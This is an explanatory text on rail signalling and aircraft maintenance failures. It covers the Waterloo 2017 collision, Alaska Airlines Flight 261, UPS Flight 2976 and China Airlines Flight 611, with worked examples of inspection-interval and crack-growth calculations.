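Hidden recommended only that British Rail monitor overtime so that nobody worked excessive amounts of it. The industry later set maximum hours for safety-critical staff, a change people often credit to Hidden. A court fined British Rail £250,000 for breaking health and safety law, but prosecutors brought no manslaughter charges. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, cited the case in 1996 when it argued for new manslaughter laws, and Parliament passed a corporate manslaughter act in 2007.

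Testing changed substantially after the crash. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the rules in force by 2017, which require different people or teams to do three kinds of test. In *verification*, testers compare the installed relays and wires with the drawings by eye, a conformity check like the wire count. Functional testers then check the electrical operation against the drawings. Principles testers rely on their own knowledge of how signalling should behave, so they have a chance of catching a mistake in the design. Testers also need a licence, with a review after five years and a full reassessment after ten.

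### Waterloo, 2017

These rules did not prevent a similar mistake at Waterloo on 15 August 2017, during work to lengthen platforms. The mistake involved a set of *points*, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. The set had three pairs of moving ends, A, B and C, which were supposed to move together. Electrical detectors sent their positions to the signalling system.

The testers were using a test desk, a panel of switches that imitated track equipment. Its designers had finished it in June 2016. A year later another team rewired the detectors and put C on a separate circuit from A and B, but nobody updated the desk, so it no longer imitated C. On 13 August a tester noticed that the C ends were not registering. A functional tester in the relay room devised a solution that used extra wires to join the two circuits. The desk worked again, and the line reopened the next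 morning with the wires still in place.

Trains ran over the points safely all day on 14 August because the rails were already in the right position. That night other testers, who didn't know about the extra wires, twice switched the points across and back. The project had planned to lock all three pairs of ends in place, but only C was secure. As A and B began to move back, current from C's detector reached their relay through the extra wires. The system therefore registered A and B as in position and cut the power to their motor, leaving them about halfway.

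Two trains arriving at the station pushed the loose rails aside and passed over them without any sign of trouble. At about 05:42 the driver of a departing train, who had a green signal, noticed that the points were wrong and braked, but the train hit a stationary engineering train at 13 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt, but disruption lasted until the middle of the next day.

As at Clapham Junction, an extra wire made no difference until later work moved something. But the railway's procedures had changed a great deal since then. RAIB found that the rules barred the functional tester from designing or installing wiring, and required a different tester to verify any change and record it on the drawings. The functional tester had held testing qualifications since 2003, but his employer's certificate of competence was revoked, and he was without it from 2012 to 2014, regaining it after mentoring.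 The investigators recommended improving the knowledge and attitudes of signalling staff, which suggests that they didn't think stricter rules alone would be enough.

RAIB warned that the lessons of Clapham Junction might be "fading from the railway industry's collective memory". CIRAS's *Watching the weak signals*, an article from the rail industry's confidential reporting service, makes the same connection and also describes an incident at Cardiff in December 2016, when engineers left disused points in an unsafe position that the signalling system could not detect. A driver spotted them in time. Two incidents in eight months are too few to tell whether such mistakes had become more common, but they do show that trained and licensed staff could still make them.

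A wire count before the line reopened might not have exposed the fault at Waterloo. The test desk had 664 connecting wires of its own, which stayed attached to the signalling system while trains were running but weren't shown on the system's drawings. The count would have differed from the drawings even without the extra wires, so a tester who found them could easily have assumed that they belonged to the desk.

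## Setting service and inspection intervals: Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and UPS Flight 2976

Many aircraft parts wear, crack or lose their grease, so they have to be inspected and serviced at set intervals for as long as they fly. If an interval is too long, a part that was sound at one check can fail before the next, even if every mechanic keeps to the schedule.

### How planners choose an interval

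To set an inspection interval, planners estimate how long damage takes to grow from the smallest size a mechanic can reliably find to the size at which the part fails. If a crack takes 10,000 flights to grow that much, an inspection every 10,000 flights gives mechanics one chance to find it, and one every 5,000 gives them two.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) says standard industry practice is to allow two chances to find damage before it becomes dangerous, with a bigger margin where engineers don't understand the damage well. The rule comes from *damage tolerance*, the principle that a structure must stay safe with a crack in it until a scheduled inspection finds the crack. The NTSB thought the rule should apply to wear too. If each inspection finds the damage nine times in ten and the two fail independently, both will miss it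 only once in a hundred times. They won't fail independently if both use the same inaccurate gauge.

Servicing jobs such as greasing need a margin as well. If grease lasts 2,500 hours, mechanics who renew it every 500 hours can miss four greasings in a row without the part running dry, but if they renew it only every 2,500 hours, one missed greasing leaves it dry.

Greasing and inspection intervals depend on each other. Proper greasing keeps wear slow, and planners count on slow wear when they set the time between inspections. Greasing less often makes fast wear more likely, and inspecting less often gives fast wear more time to destroy the part before anyone measures it. An airline that lengthens both intervals uses up both safety margins, though each decision can look safe to people who assume the other margin remains.

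### A steel screw in a softer nut

Flight 261 was a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, a jet descended from the DC-9. A *jackscrew* tilts the horizontal stabiliser, at the top of the tail, to keep the aircraft balanced in flight. An electric motor turns a long steel screw inside a nut fixed to the fin, and the screw moves up or down through the nut, carrying the front edge of the stabiliser with it.

The nut is aluminium bronze, which is softer than the screw, so nearly all the wear happens in the nut. Its threads are about 0.15 inches thick when new. Mechanics estimate the wear by pulling on the stabiliser and measuring how far the screw shifts in the nut, a distance called *end play*. A new jackscrew has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play, and mechanics must replace it if the end play exceeds 0.040 inches.

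Douglas, the original manufacturer, expected the part to last 30,000 hours and at first asked for no wear checks. Within about a year of the DC-9 entering service, airlines found six nuts wearing roughly six or seven times faster than predicted. Douglas hardened the screw, set the 0.040-inch limit and introduced the end play check. Tests on the hardened screws gave a wear rate of about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flying hours, which became the expected rate.

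The limit left a wide margin of strength. A manager at Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas by then, told the inquiry that a nut at 0.040 inches was still ten times stronger than the highest loads in the design required. The nut also had two separate spiral threads, so that one could carry the load if the other failed. But both threads carried load on every flight and ran short of grease together, so the second gave no protection against wear. The 90 bolts of the British Airways windscreen had the same weakness, since one mistake affected nearly all of them.

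### How Alaska stretched both intervals

Alaska Airlines changed its maintenance schedule several times between 1985 and 1996. From 1988 it set the interval for the wear check in months only, and from 1996 it did the same for greasing. The NTSB converted these intervals to flight hours based on how much the aircraft were flying.

| From | Greasing the jackscrew | Checking it for wear |
|---|---|---|
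| 1985 | Every 700 hours | Every 5,000 hours |
| 1987 | Every 500 hours | Every 5,000 hours |
| 1988 | Every 1,000 hours | Every 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | Every 1,200 hours | No change |
| 1994 | Every 1,600 hours | No change |
| 1996 | Every 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | Every 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |
| After the crash | Every 650 hours | Every 2,000 hours |

In 1987 mechanics were due to grease the screw ten times between wear checks, but by 1996 they were due to grease it fewer than four times. Most of the airline's jackscrews wore normally on the 1996 schedule, so the grease evidently lasted the 2,550 hours between greasings. Mechanics could therefore probably have missed four greasings in a row on the 1987 schedule without harm, but nobody had shown that the screw could survive even one miss on the 1996 schedule.

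The longer interval between wear checks removed the second margin. In laboratory tests, the nut's metal wore roughly ten times faster without grease, at about 0.010 inches per 1,000 hours. A nut that passed a check at exactly 0.040 inches and then ran dry would have reached 0.090 after 5,000 hours, just short of the point at which the NTSB thought the threads would start to bend. After 9,550 hours it would have reached about 0.135, and the threads on Flight 261 stripped at roughly 0.133.

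Setting the interval in months made things worse because wear depends on flying, and Alaska was flying its aircraft more each year. Its 30-month interval matched the manufacturer's recommended calendar limit, but the manufacturer also set a limit of 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours, with the check due at whichever limit came first, months or hours. Alaska was the only US airline whose wear check had no limit in flight hours.

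### The measurement at the limit

The aircraft entered a C check at Oakland, California, on 26 September 1997. The next day a mechanic and an inspector measured the end play in its jackscrew assembly at 0.040 inches. That was within the allowed limit, but they recorded it and planned to replace the nut. The mechanic had never seen so much wear in such a young aircraft. The inspector later said that 0.040 left no margin, "especially if you got another two years" before the next check.

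Alaska had no spare jackscrew in stock and nobody ordered one. The paperwork also cited an engineering order for another aircraft model, which added to the confusion, and one shift wrote in its handover note that a Tuesday departure looked doubtful. That Tuesday, the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the planned replacement and asked for a new measurement, reasoning that nobody should have written up a reading within limits. Two other workers measured 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft left at 3 a.m. on 2 October.

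Five matching readings show that a measurement is repeatable, but it can still be inaccurate. The NTSB found that the check could be off by up to 0.030 inches in either direction. Alaska's tool for pulling on the stabiliser also differed from the manufacturer's drawing, and copies of it sometimes read up to 0.005 inches low. Alaska said Douglas had made the tool, but the NTSB disagreed. The investigators could not tell whether the tool had made any difference. The real figure in 1997 may have been over the limit.

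An earlier reading would have helped more than a sixth attempt, because comparing the two readings would have given mechanics the rate of wear. Alaska had checked the same jackscrew in May 1995, but no rule required mechanics to record a result that was within limits. If the nut started at 0.007 inches, the figure the NTSB assumed for other nuts, a reading of 0.033 after 17,699 hours meant it was wearing about one and a half times as fast as expected, and a reading of 0.040 meant nearly twice as fast.

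A new jackscrew might have saved the aircraft. If it had started with 0.007 inches of end play and worn as fast as the old one did from then on, it would have had about 0.12 inches by the next check, due in March 2000. It would have been badly worn but might still have held.

### Expected and actual wear

The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 hours in the 28 months between the 1997 check and the crash, or about 320 hours a month. The NTSB assumed that the threads stripped at about 0.133 inches of wear, which gives an average wear rate of about 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours. The table starts from the 0.033-inch reading.

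| End play reaches | At the expected rate (0.001) | At the average actual rate (0.012) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 inches, the limit | After 7,000 hours, in summer 1999 | After about 580 hours, in late November 1997 |
| 0.133 inches, threads strip | After 100,000 hours, in about 2024 | After about 8,300 hours, in December 1999 |

The last date is several weeks too early because 0.012 is slightly high for the hours flown. Wear was probably also uneven, so the November date is only a rough guide. Still, the jackscrew was probably over the limit for most of those 28 months.

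Even at the expected wear rate, the nut would have passed its limit about seven months before the next check. That would have been harmless, because its end play would have reached only about 0.043 inches by March 2000. The long interval was therefore reasonable for a well-greased screw, but it failed when the nut wore faster than expected, which was the situation the check existed to catch.

To give mechanics two chances to catch the wear, Alaska would have needed a check at least every 4,400 hours or so. The manufacturer's first recommendation, 3,600 hours, would have done so. Its later figures of 7,000 and 7,200 hours would have given one chance, as would Alaska's own interval in 1985. Alaska's later 9,550-hour interval gave none. The NTSB accepted that the manufacturer's later recommendations were inadequate, but noted that following either would have meant a check 1,800 to 2,000 hours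 before the accident.

### 31 January 2000

Flight 261 left Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for San Francisco and Seattle with 83 passengers and five crew. About 13 minutes later, as it climbed through 23,400 feet, the stabiliser jammed. The pilots flew on by hand, at first pulling on the controls with up to 50 pounds of force. They discussed the problem by radio with the airline's maintenance staff and decided to divert to Los Angeles.

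At 16:09 the pilots tried the system again and the jam broke free. The aircraft dived from about 31,000 feet to between 23,000 and 24,000 feet in about 80 seconds before they regained control. With the nut's threads gone, only a stop at the bottom of the screw was holding the stabiliser. The stop failed ten minutes later, and the aircraft dived again and hit the Pacific off Anacapa Island, California, killing all 88 people aboard. Salvage crews recovered the screw with thin strips of the nut's threads still wrapped around it.

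### The missing grease

Investigators found no usable grease inside the nut or on the part of the screw that runs through it. Seven and a half days in the sea don't explain this, because tests showed that seawater removes little grease, and other parts of the wreck still had plenty. The passage through which mechanics pump grease into the nut should have been full of fresh grease, but it held a dry, claylike residue.

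Alaska's records listed greasings in June 1998, January 1999 and September 1999. The mechanic responsible for the last one said the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing estimated about four and a half hours of labour. He also couldn't remember checking whether grease came out of the top of the nut, which shows that it has gone through. About 40 per cent of the other fittings on the same task card held dry or partly dry grease, while the grease in rudder fittings that a different mechanic had serviced in January 1999 was mostly fresh.

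A single bad greasing can't account for all the wear. The aircraft flew only about 1,300 hours after September 1999, which without grease would have worn away about 0.013 inches of the roughly 0.100 inches lost. Even 9,000 hours without grease would have worn away only about 0.090 inches. So either the screw was short of grease for most of the time since the 1997 check, or the nut was already more worn than the mechanics measured. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed or botched more than one greasing, but could not determine how many.

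Greasing the jackscrew was easy to do badly. The access panels were so small that a mechanic's hand blocked the view of the screw, and the same person did the work and signed for it. The NTSB recommended larger panels and an inspector's signature. Alaska had also switched to a new brand of grease in 1997 without proper approval, but the NTSB found that the new grease protected the metal at least as well as the old one in tests.

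### Alaska's defence and the regulator's part

Alaska's maintenance intervals looked reasonable on paper. Its greasing interval was well within the manufacturer's latest recommendation of 3,600 hours, and its 30-month wear check matched the manufacturer's calendar limit. The airline had also studied the C-check records of five aircraft before asking to extend the interval. Those records showed problems with two greasing jobs, which the airline kept on a shorter schedule, but greasing the jackscrew was not one of them. The FAA approved the resulting schedule.

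Other airlines' experience gives the defence some support. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that US Airways greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, almost the same interval as Alaska, and had no reportable problems among 62 aircraft. Hawaiian Airlines greased them every 1,000 hours and had problems on three of 15. The NTSB attributed Hawaiian's fastest wear to grit in the grease. In the manufacturer's 1991 survey, DC-9 operators greased less often than MD-80 operators but reported slightly slower wear.

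This evidence shows that about 2,500 hours can be enough when mechanics do the job properly, but it doesn't show how poorly they could do it before that interval became unsafe. According to The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines' 'can-do' ethic go too far?* (2000), six of Alaska's 34 aircraft failed an emergency inspection after the crash, against 16 of 1,073 at other airlines. This difference suggests that workmanship was the main problem. The NTSB likewise named insufficient greasing as the cause and the two extensions as contributing factors.

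Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blamed the lack of grease, combined with the airline's long interval between wear checks. But the manufacturer contributed to the problem too. The 3,600-hour greasing recommendation came from an industry committee, with an FAA chairman, that had moved a whole package of jobs to the C check without analysing each one. The committee did not consider Douglas's earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours. Boeing's design engineers did not take part in the change or know about it.

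Alaska's five-aircraft study had a similar flaw. The NTSB objected that a clean maintenance record does not justify a longer interval for a critical job. A part that rarely goes wrong produces few records, and a small sample is likely to miss the few cases where it does. If three aircraft in a fleet of 40 had been wearing fast, a random sample of five would have missed all three about two times in three. The records also came from aircraft maintained on the old intervals, so they provided little evidence about the new ones.

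The FAA inspector responsible for Alaska accepted the longer greasing interval because the manufacturer's latest documents allowed an even longer one. The FAA's oversight weakened after it introduced a new system for supervising airlines in October 1998. The inspector testified that inspectors lost much of their time for visits and that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". His office warned in November 1999 that its staffing had reached a critical point. After the crash, an FAA team found such serious faults in Alaska's maintenance that the agency proposed to suspend the airline's authority to do heavy checks, but it accepted a plan of improvements instead.

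The FAA also ordered the shorter intervals now in force. The NTSB thought greasing every 650 hours was probably enough but worried about the 2,000-hour wear check. One Hawaiian Airlines nut had worn at 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. A nut wearing at that rate from just inside the limit would reach about 0.099 inches of wear after two intervals, so one missed check could bring it close to failure. The NTSB preferred a design that would keep the airplane controllable even if the threads stripped, because any schedule depends on people doing the work.

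### UPS Flight 2976: a known defect

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft bound for Honolulu lost its left engine on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The MD-11 is a later development of the DC-10. The engine and its pylon came off just after the nose lifted, and according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*, the aircraft never rose above 30 feet. The three crew and 12 people on the ground died.

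On UPS Flight 2976 at Louisville, a bearing in the engine mounting had cracked from use, not from a faulty repair. Boeing had known about this type of cracking for at least 14 years, but the inspections in force were inadequate to detect it. On American Airlines Flight 191 in 1979, by contrast, mechanics had cracked the engine mounting with a forklift.

In the bearing at the back of each pylon, the ball sits in a steel ring, the *race*, which two metal lugs hold in place. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the agency's laboratory found the race split into front and back halves and both lugs broken. Fatigue cracks had started all the way round the edge of a groove on the race's inner surface and had spread through about 75 per cent of the broken surface before the rest gave way.

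Boeing had written to operators about this bearing on 7 February 2011. By then four races had failed on three aircraft, and every failure had started at the same groove. Mechanics had noticed the failures because the halves of a split race can slide out past the faces of the lugs. Boeing told operators that a failed race "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It added a check for protruding races to the maintenance manual and said that the regular visual inspections of the mounting, normally every 60 months, would cover the bearing. Boeing recommended fitting a newer bearing, which had no groove, when an old one needed replacing, but airlines could still fit the old type.

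To choose an inspection interval for the race, somebody would have needed to estimate how long the lugs could last after it split. Because a split race had been judged harmless, there was little reason to do so. The sign that mechanics were looking for also appeared only after the race had broken completely, which left them less time to act than if they had used a method that could find the crack while it was growing.

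The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* dates the last general visual inspection of the left mounting to October 2021. Such an inspection checks an area for obvious damage without taking much apart. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that these bearings sit so deep in the mounting that faults are hard to see unless mechanics remove the engine. On a 60-month cycle, the next inspection would have come nearly a year after the crash.

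### A longer interval for the close inspection

The more thorough inspection was due after a set number of flights. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to extend the interval from 19,900 flights to 29,260 so that airlines could do more of their heavy maintenance in one visit. Alaska had moved its jackscrew check for a similar reason, as part of a package. The UPS aircraft had made 21,043 flights when it crashed, so under the old interval the inspection would have been due at least 1,143 flights earlier.

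That inspection might have found the broken race, depending on when it split, which nobody has established. But the old interval of 19,900 flights was already too long for a part that could fail much sooner. Before Boeing asked for the extension, it had received reports of seven faulty bearings on aircraft well short of that number, which was a reason to shorten the interval. Three more reports followed before the crash.

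### What the companies say

At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead the lugs to break. In filings released in July, UPS argued that it had relied on Boeing's assurance. Boeing had put the improved inspection in its maintenance manual but had never added it to the federally approved schedule, so the inspection remained optional and UPS did not adopt it. UPS also said that the crash was inevitable once the pylon had come off.

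The contractor that maintained the aircraft, STE San Antonio Aerospace, said that UPS had asked its mechanics to look for corrosion but not for failed bearings. It agreed with UPS that Boeing's message was contradictory. Boeing had told operators in a single letter both that the existing inspections of the mounting were sufficient and that the inspection of the bearing needed to change.

Z93 Country (2026), a local radio station, reported that UPS went further at the hearing, saying it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cut off that line of questioning as speculative. After the crash, UPS inspected its fleet of 26 MD-11s and found three with races that had moved out of place. So inspectors who knew what to look for could find the fault, at least once the race had shifted. UPS may still be right that the routine visual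 inspection would have missed it, but that would be a reason to improve the inspection.

Guzzetti, the former NTSB investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the contractor all had some part in the failure. The evidence so far supports that. Boeing's part looks the largest, because it had the reports from every operator and the others relied on its judgement. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. As of July 2026, its final report seemed likely to appear late that year or early in 2027.

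FedEx began flying its MD-11s again in May 2026, after the FAA approved Boeing's plan for keeping them safe, while UPS retired its MD-11s. Airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, whatever their condition. United Airlines' engineers had found fixed age limits useless for most aircraft parts, but a limit makes sense for a bearing that cracks with use where mechanics can barely see it.

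## Reassessing old repairs: China Airlines Flight 611

Planners can set an inspection interval for a part found on every aircraft of a type because the manufacturer has tested it and other airlines report its faults. A repair exists on only one aircraft, and the planners who wrote that aircraft's schedule assumed that any repair had restored the original strength. Someone therefore has to check whether old repairs did so. The Taiwanese airline China Airlines began these checks on one of its Boeing 747s in November 2001 and planned to do most of the work a year later, but the aircraft broke up over the Taiwan Strait on 25 May 2002, killing all 225 people aboard.

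### A patch over scratched skin

The 747 was six months old when it scraped its tail on landing at Hong Kong on 7 February 1980. *In-Flight Breakup Over the Taiwan Strait Northeast of Makung, Penghu Island* (2005), by Taiwan's accident investigation agency, the Aviation Safety Council, is the main account of what followed. A crew flew the aircraft home unpressurised the same day, and mechanics riveted temporary doublers over the scraped skin. The airline's engineers called for a permanent repair within four months, following Boeing's structural repair manual.

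The manual allowed mechanics to sand out shallow scratches. If the damage was more than 11 inches long, the sanding had to leave at least 85 per cent of the skin's thickness, and the damage had to be well clear of any rivet hole. Otherwise they had to replace the skin, or cut out the damaged part and rivet a doubler over the opening.

Between 23 and 26 May 1980, mechanics sanded the scratches, left the skin in place and riveted a 125-by-23-inch doubler over it. The deepest scratch that investigators later measured went through 13.5 per cent of the skin's thickness, so a mechanic looking only at depth could have accepted it. But the scratches were more than 20 inches long and several ran through rivet holes, which put the damage outside the manual's limits.

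The doubler was also too small. Outside its outer row of rivets, the skin carried the full load, even where the edge of the doubler covered it. According to the FAA's accident study, *Boeing 747-200*, a proper repair extends two or three rows of fasteners into undamaged metal. On this aircraft, some scratches lay just outside the last row, where the doubler hid them but did not reinforce the skin.

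The scratches also ran lengthwise, which was the worst direction. Cabin pressure stretches the fuselage skin around its circumference, at right angles to the scratches, so stress concentrated at the bottom of each one.

### A logbook entry that looked complete

The logbook entry for 25 May 1980 includes the words "Peel area cut out & trim" and cites Boeing's manual. Anyone who read it later would have assumed that the damaged skin had been removed. The airline could not find any drawings, work cards or inspectors' signatures for the job, and told the Aviation Safety Council that it had moved its records several times since 1980.

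The airline had classed the repair as minor, so it did not report it to Taiwan's aviation regulator. Records of minor repairs had to be kept for only 90 days. The council considered the repair major, partly because staff had entered it on the logbook's page for major repairs. If so, the airline should have kept the records until two years after the aircraft was destroyed.

Two retired men gave the council conflicting accounts. The airline's former chief structural engineer said that cutting out such a large area would have been difficult, so the engineers decided to put a doubler directly over the damaged skin, as in the temporary repair. He said he had asked Boeing's representative in Taipei to tell Boeing about this, and had taken the lack of a reply as agreement. The representative said nobody had consulted him about the permanent repair and he never saw it. He thought a repair done by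 the manual did not need to involve him. Boeing found no record that anyone had told it the repair was complete.

The wreckage supports the engineer's account of the repair, but no document shows that Boeing knew about it. Boeing's silence was weak evidence that it consented, because its representative had earlier reported that the airline would follow the manual. The council concluded only that communication between the two companies had failed. It added that the representative must have seen the scratches and could have asked how the airline planned to deal with them.

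### Cracks that grew inwards

The aircraft made more than 20,000 flights after the repair. Cracks started at the scratches on the outer surface and grew inwards through skin about 1.8 millimetres thick. Many cracks grew side by side, so the damage may already have been long when it first showed on the inside. More often, a crack goes through the skin in one place and then lengthens, which gives inspectors time to find it while it is short.

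| Crack | Length |
|---|---|
| Longest single fatigue crack | 15.1 inches (38 cm) |
| All the fatigue cracks added together | 25.4 inches (65 cm) |
| Calculated length at which the skin could no longer carry normal loads | 58 inches (1.5 m) |
| Continuous crack before the break-up, according to the council | At least 71 inches (1.8 m) |
| Continuous crack before the break-up, according to Boeing's laboratory | About 93 inches (2.4 m) |

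The two largest figures come from indirect evidence. Each time the cabin pressurised, the crack opened slightly and its edge rubbed against the underside of the doubler. Investigators found rubbing marks along 71 inches of the doubler. Boeing's laboratory also found, over about 93 inches of the broken edge, evenly spaced marks and places where the two sides of the crack had repeatedly pressed together.

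These lengths are hard to reconcile with the calculation. If the skin could not carry normal loads with a 58-inch crack, it should not have survived enough flights with a 71-inch one to leave rubbing marks. The calculation may have been somewhat pessimistic, or the marks at the ends may have had another cause, though the Aviation Safety Council thought this unlikely. Either way, an inspector should have noticed a much shorter crack on bare skin.

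The spacing of the striations showed that the cracks took between about 2,400 and 11,000 flights to grow through the skin, depending on the location. Investigators could not tell when that growth began. If it began soon after the repair, the crack was through the skin by the early 1990s, but if it began late, the crack may have come through only in the last few years before the accident. The NTSB knew of other repairs over hidden damage where cracking began long afterwards and then led to failure within about 4,000 flights.

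### What inspectors could see

The area was not neglected.

| Date | Flights since new | Work near the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1987 | 6,676 | Internal structural inspection | No faults recorded |
| Late 1993 | 12,855 | Internal structural and corrosion inspections | No faults recorded in this area |
| December 1998 to January 1999 | 18,241 | Two internal visual inspections | 17 defects near the patch, but not the crack |
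| November 2001 | 20,837 | Photographs of every patch, from outside | Stains visible, but nobody acted on them |
| 25 May 2002 | 21,398 | | Break-up |

The doubler hid the crack from outside and kept the cracked skin from bulging, and the cabin still held its pressure. The airline's usual instrument for finding cracks, a high-frequency eddy current probe, cannot detect one through a doubler. The crack was not visible from inside until it had gone through the skin.

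The inspector in 1998 was evidently looking carefully, since the 17 defects he found included cracked floor supports and corroded stiffeners. But nobody had cleaned the area before the first of the two inspections, for which the airline allowed half an hour. For the second, he used a flashlight, a mirror and whatever lights other crews had left there, without his magnifying glass, which he had left in his office. The aircraft made another 3,157 flights before it broke up, so the crack may not have reached the inner surface by 1998, in which case better lighting would not have helped.

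The 1998 inspection was also 13 months late. It was part of a corrosion programme that required inspections every four years, because corrosion depends on time. The airline's computer could schedule work only by flying hours, so staff had converted the four years into an estimated number of hours. The aircraft then flew less than expected, which delayed the inspection. Alaska Airlines had made the opposite mistake with its jackscrews by scheduling wear checks by months rather than flying hours.

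The Aviation Safety Council did not blame the delay for the accident. But under the original four-year cycle, the next internal inspection would have been due in November 2001, and the delay pushed it to the end of 2002. By November 2001 air was probably leaking through the skin, so an inspector inside would have had a much better chance of finding the damage than in 1998.

### Stains in a photograph

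In May 2001 China Airlines adopted a new programme for reassessing repairs to pressurised fuselages. Its engineers mapped and photographed the aircraft's 31 doublers that November. The airline had records for only 22 of them.

The photographs of the tail-strike doubler show brown streaks running backwards from the part of the patch that covered the middle of the main crack. Their direction suggests that airflow in flight drew them out. Another trace started at the same point as one of the streaks but ran forwards and downhill, as liquid would on a parked aircraft. Mechanics have long treated such stains, like the nicotine on the Japan Air Lines bulkhead, as a sign of leaking cabin air.

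The leak may have come through corrosion holes as well as the crack. The skin under the doubler had corroded through in three places, one of them near the middle of the main crack. Either kind of damage called for removing the doubler.

The airline planned to assess the repairs properly at the next C check in November 2002. The deadline was 22,000 flights, and the aircraft was 602 flights short when it crashed. The Aviation Safety Council accepted that the schedule was reasonable, since the airline needed to know how much work the repairs would take. It also argued that an airline should not wait for a deadline when a safety measure is available.

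Reading the photographs better would have mattered more than an earlier date. Under the American rule behind the programme, if the first survey found a repair in bad condition, the airline had to correct it before the aircraft flew again. The engineers had the evidence six months before the accident, but apparently nobody recognised it.

### 25 May 2002

Flight 611 took off from Taipei for Hong Kong soon after 15:07 with 206 passengers and 19 crew. The climb was normal. At 15:27:59, as the aircraft neared 35,000 feet, both flight recorders stopped because the break-up had cut their power cables in the rear fuselage. The radar transponder, near the front, worked for about 15 seconds longer.

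Floor-level vents helped investigators trace the start of the failure to the rear fuselage. These panels swing open if the pressure below the floor suddenly drops. Of the panels whose position investigators could establish, all eight from the forward cabin were closed and all four from the rear were open. Debris from the rear fuselage struck the fin, and the whole tail came off. The engines also separated in the air. The wings and forward fuselage fell together and hit the sea almost level.

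Salvage crews worked for nearly five months but never recovered a large part of the rear fuselage or the bodies of 50 of the victims. The Aviation Safety Council therefore described a failure of the lower rear fuselage as "highly likely" rather than certain. It did not name a single probable cause. Its findings related to probable cause were that the repair had not followed Boeing's manual, that the doubler did not extend far enough, and that fatigue cracks had grown from the scratches until they were long enough to break the fuselage. It also found that maintenance inspections had missed the bad repair and the cracks.

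The council ruled out a collision, a bomb, a fuel tank explosion and an open cargo door. Although some pieces are missing, the physical evidence that the breakup began at the repair is strong, because the cracks, rubbing marks and stains all centre there.

### How engineers reassess a repair

A damage tolerance evaluation of a repair starts with a walk around the aircraft, because the records are often incomplete. Airline staff find every repair and note its size, its position, its rivets and how close it is to other repairs. The FAA's *Repair Assessment for Pressurized Fuselages* (2000), the American rule that China Airlines was following, then sorts repairs into three categories:

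| Category | Type of repair | What the airline must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent, and as easy to inspect as the skin around it | Normal inspections |
| B | Permanent, but in need of more attention | Extra inspections at set intervals |
| C | Temporary | Replace it by a set limit, possibly with extra inspections until then |

If a repair needs extra inspections, engineers set the interval the same way as for other parts. They take the number of flights a crack needs to grow from detectable to critical size and divide it by a safety factor, often two. If the interval is impractically short, or the area cannot be inspected properly, the airline replaces the repair. The manufacturer does most of the calculations in advance so that technicians who are not fatigue specialists can assess repairs.

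Engineers commonly estimate the growth with Paris's law, named after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

- *a* is the length of the crack. If the crack grows at both ends, *a* is half its length.
- *N* is the number of flight cycles, so da/dN is the growth in one flight.
- *ΔK* measures how much the pull at the tip of the crack changes during a flight. For a crack in a wide, flat sheet it equals Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the change in stress between the ground and cruising height.
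- *C* and *m* are constants that engineers find by testing samples of the metal.

For many aluminium alloys, *m* is about 3. The power of 1.43 measured in the Japan Air Lines bulkhead corresponds to an *m* of about 2.9, because ΔK rises with the square root of crack length.

**Illustrative calculation, with round figures that do not describe any real aircraft.** Suppose that *m* is 3, that *C* is 10⁻¹⁰ (with lengths in metres and stress in megapascals) and that the stress changes by 100 megapascals on each flight. Adding up the growth from a starting size *a₁* to a critical size *a₂* gives

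N = 2 ÷ [C(Δσ√π)³] × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂)

If inspectors can find a crack when *a* is 10 millimetres, and the skin fails when *a* is 160 millimetres, the crack takes 3,592 × (10 − 2.5), or about 27,000, flights to grow from the first size to the second. With a safety factor of two, the airline would inspect every 13,500 flights.

Suppose something covers the crack, so that inspectors can't find it until *a* is 40 millimetres. The time left falls to about 9,000 flights and the inspection interval to 4,500. If the crack is uncovered but the skin is weaker and fails at 40 millimetres instead of 160, about 18,000 flights are left. A crack spends most of its life short, so the size at which inspectors can first see it usually matters more than the size at which it becomes fatal.

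The same calculation would have been badly wrong for Flight 611. It describes a single crack that lengthens steadily, but this skin had dozens of cracks that grew inwards at the same time and joined up. An engineer would also have needed to know about the scratches, but one working from the logbook would have assumed that the damaged skin had been removed and started the calculation from sound metal.

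### The odds over several inspections

The *probability of detection*, *p*, is the chance that one inspection finds a flaw of a given size, so one inspection misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If the inspections are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per inspection (*p*) | One inspection | Two | Three | Five |
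|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

In the table, even mediocre inspections look effective if there are enough of them. This result depends on each inspection having an independent chance of finding the crack. That assumption is reasonable if inspectors miss cracks because they are tired or looking the wrong way, but it fails if something hides the crack from all of them.

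If patches completely hid one crack in five, and each inspection had a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the others, five inspections would find about 78 per cent of all the cracks, compared with 97 per cent if none were hidden. Further inspections could not raise the total above 80 per cent.

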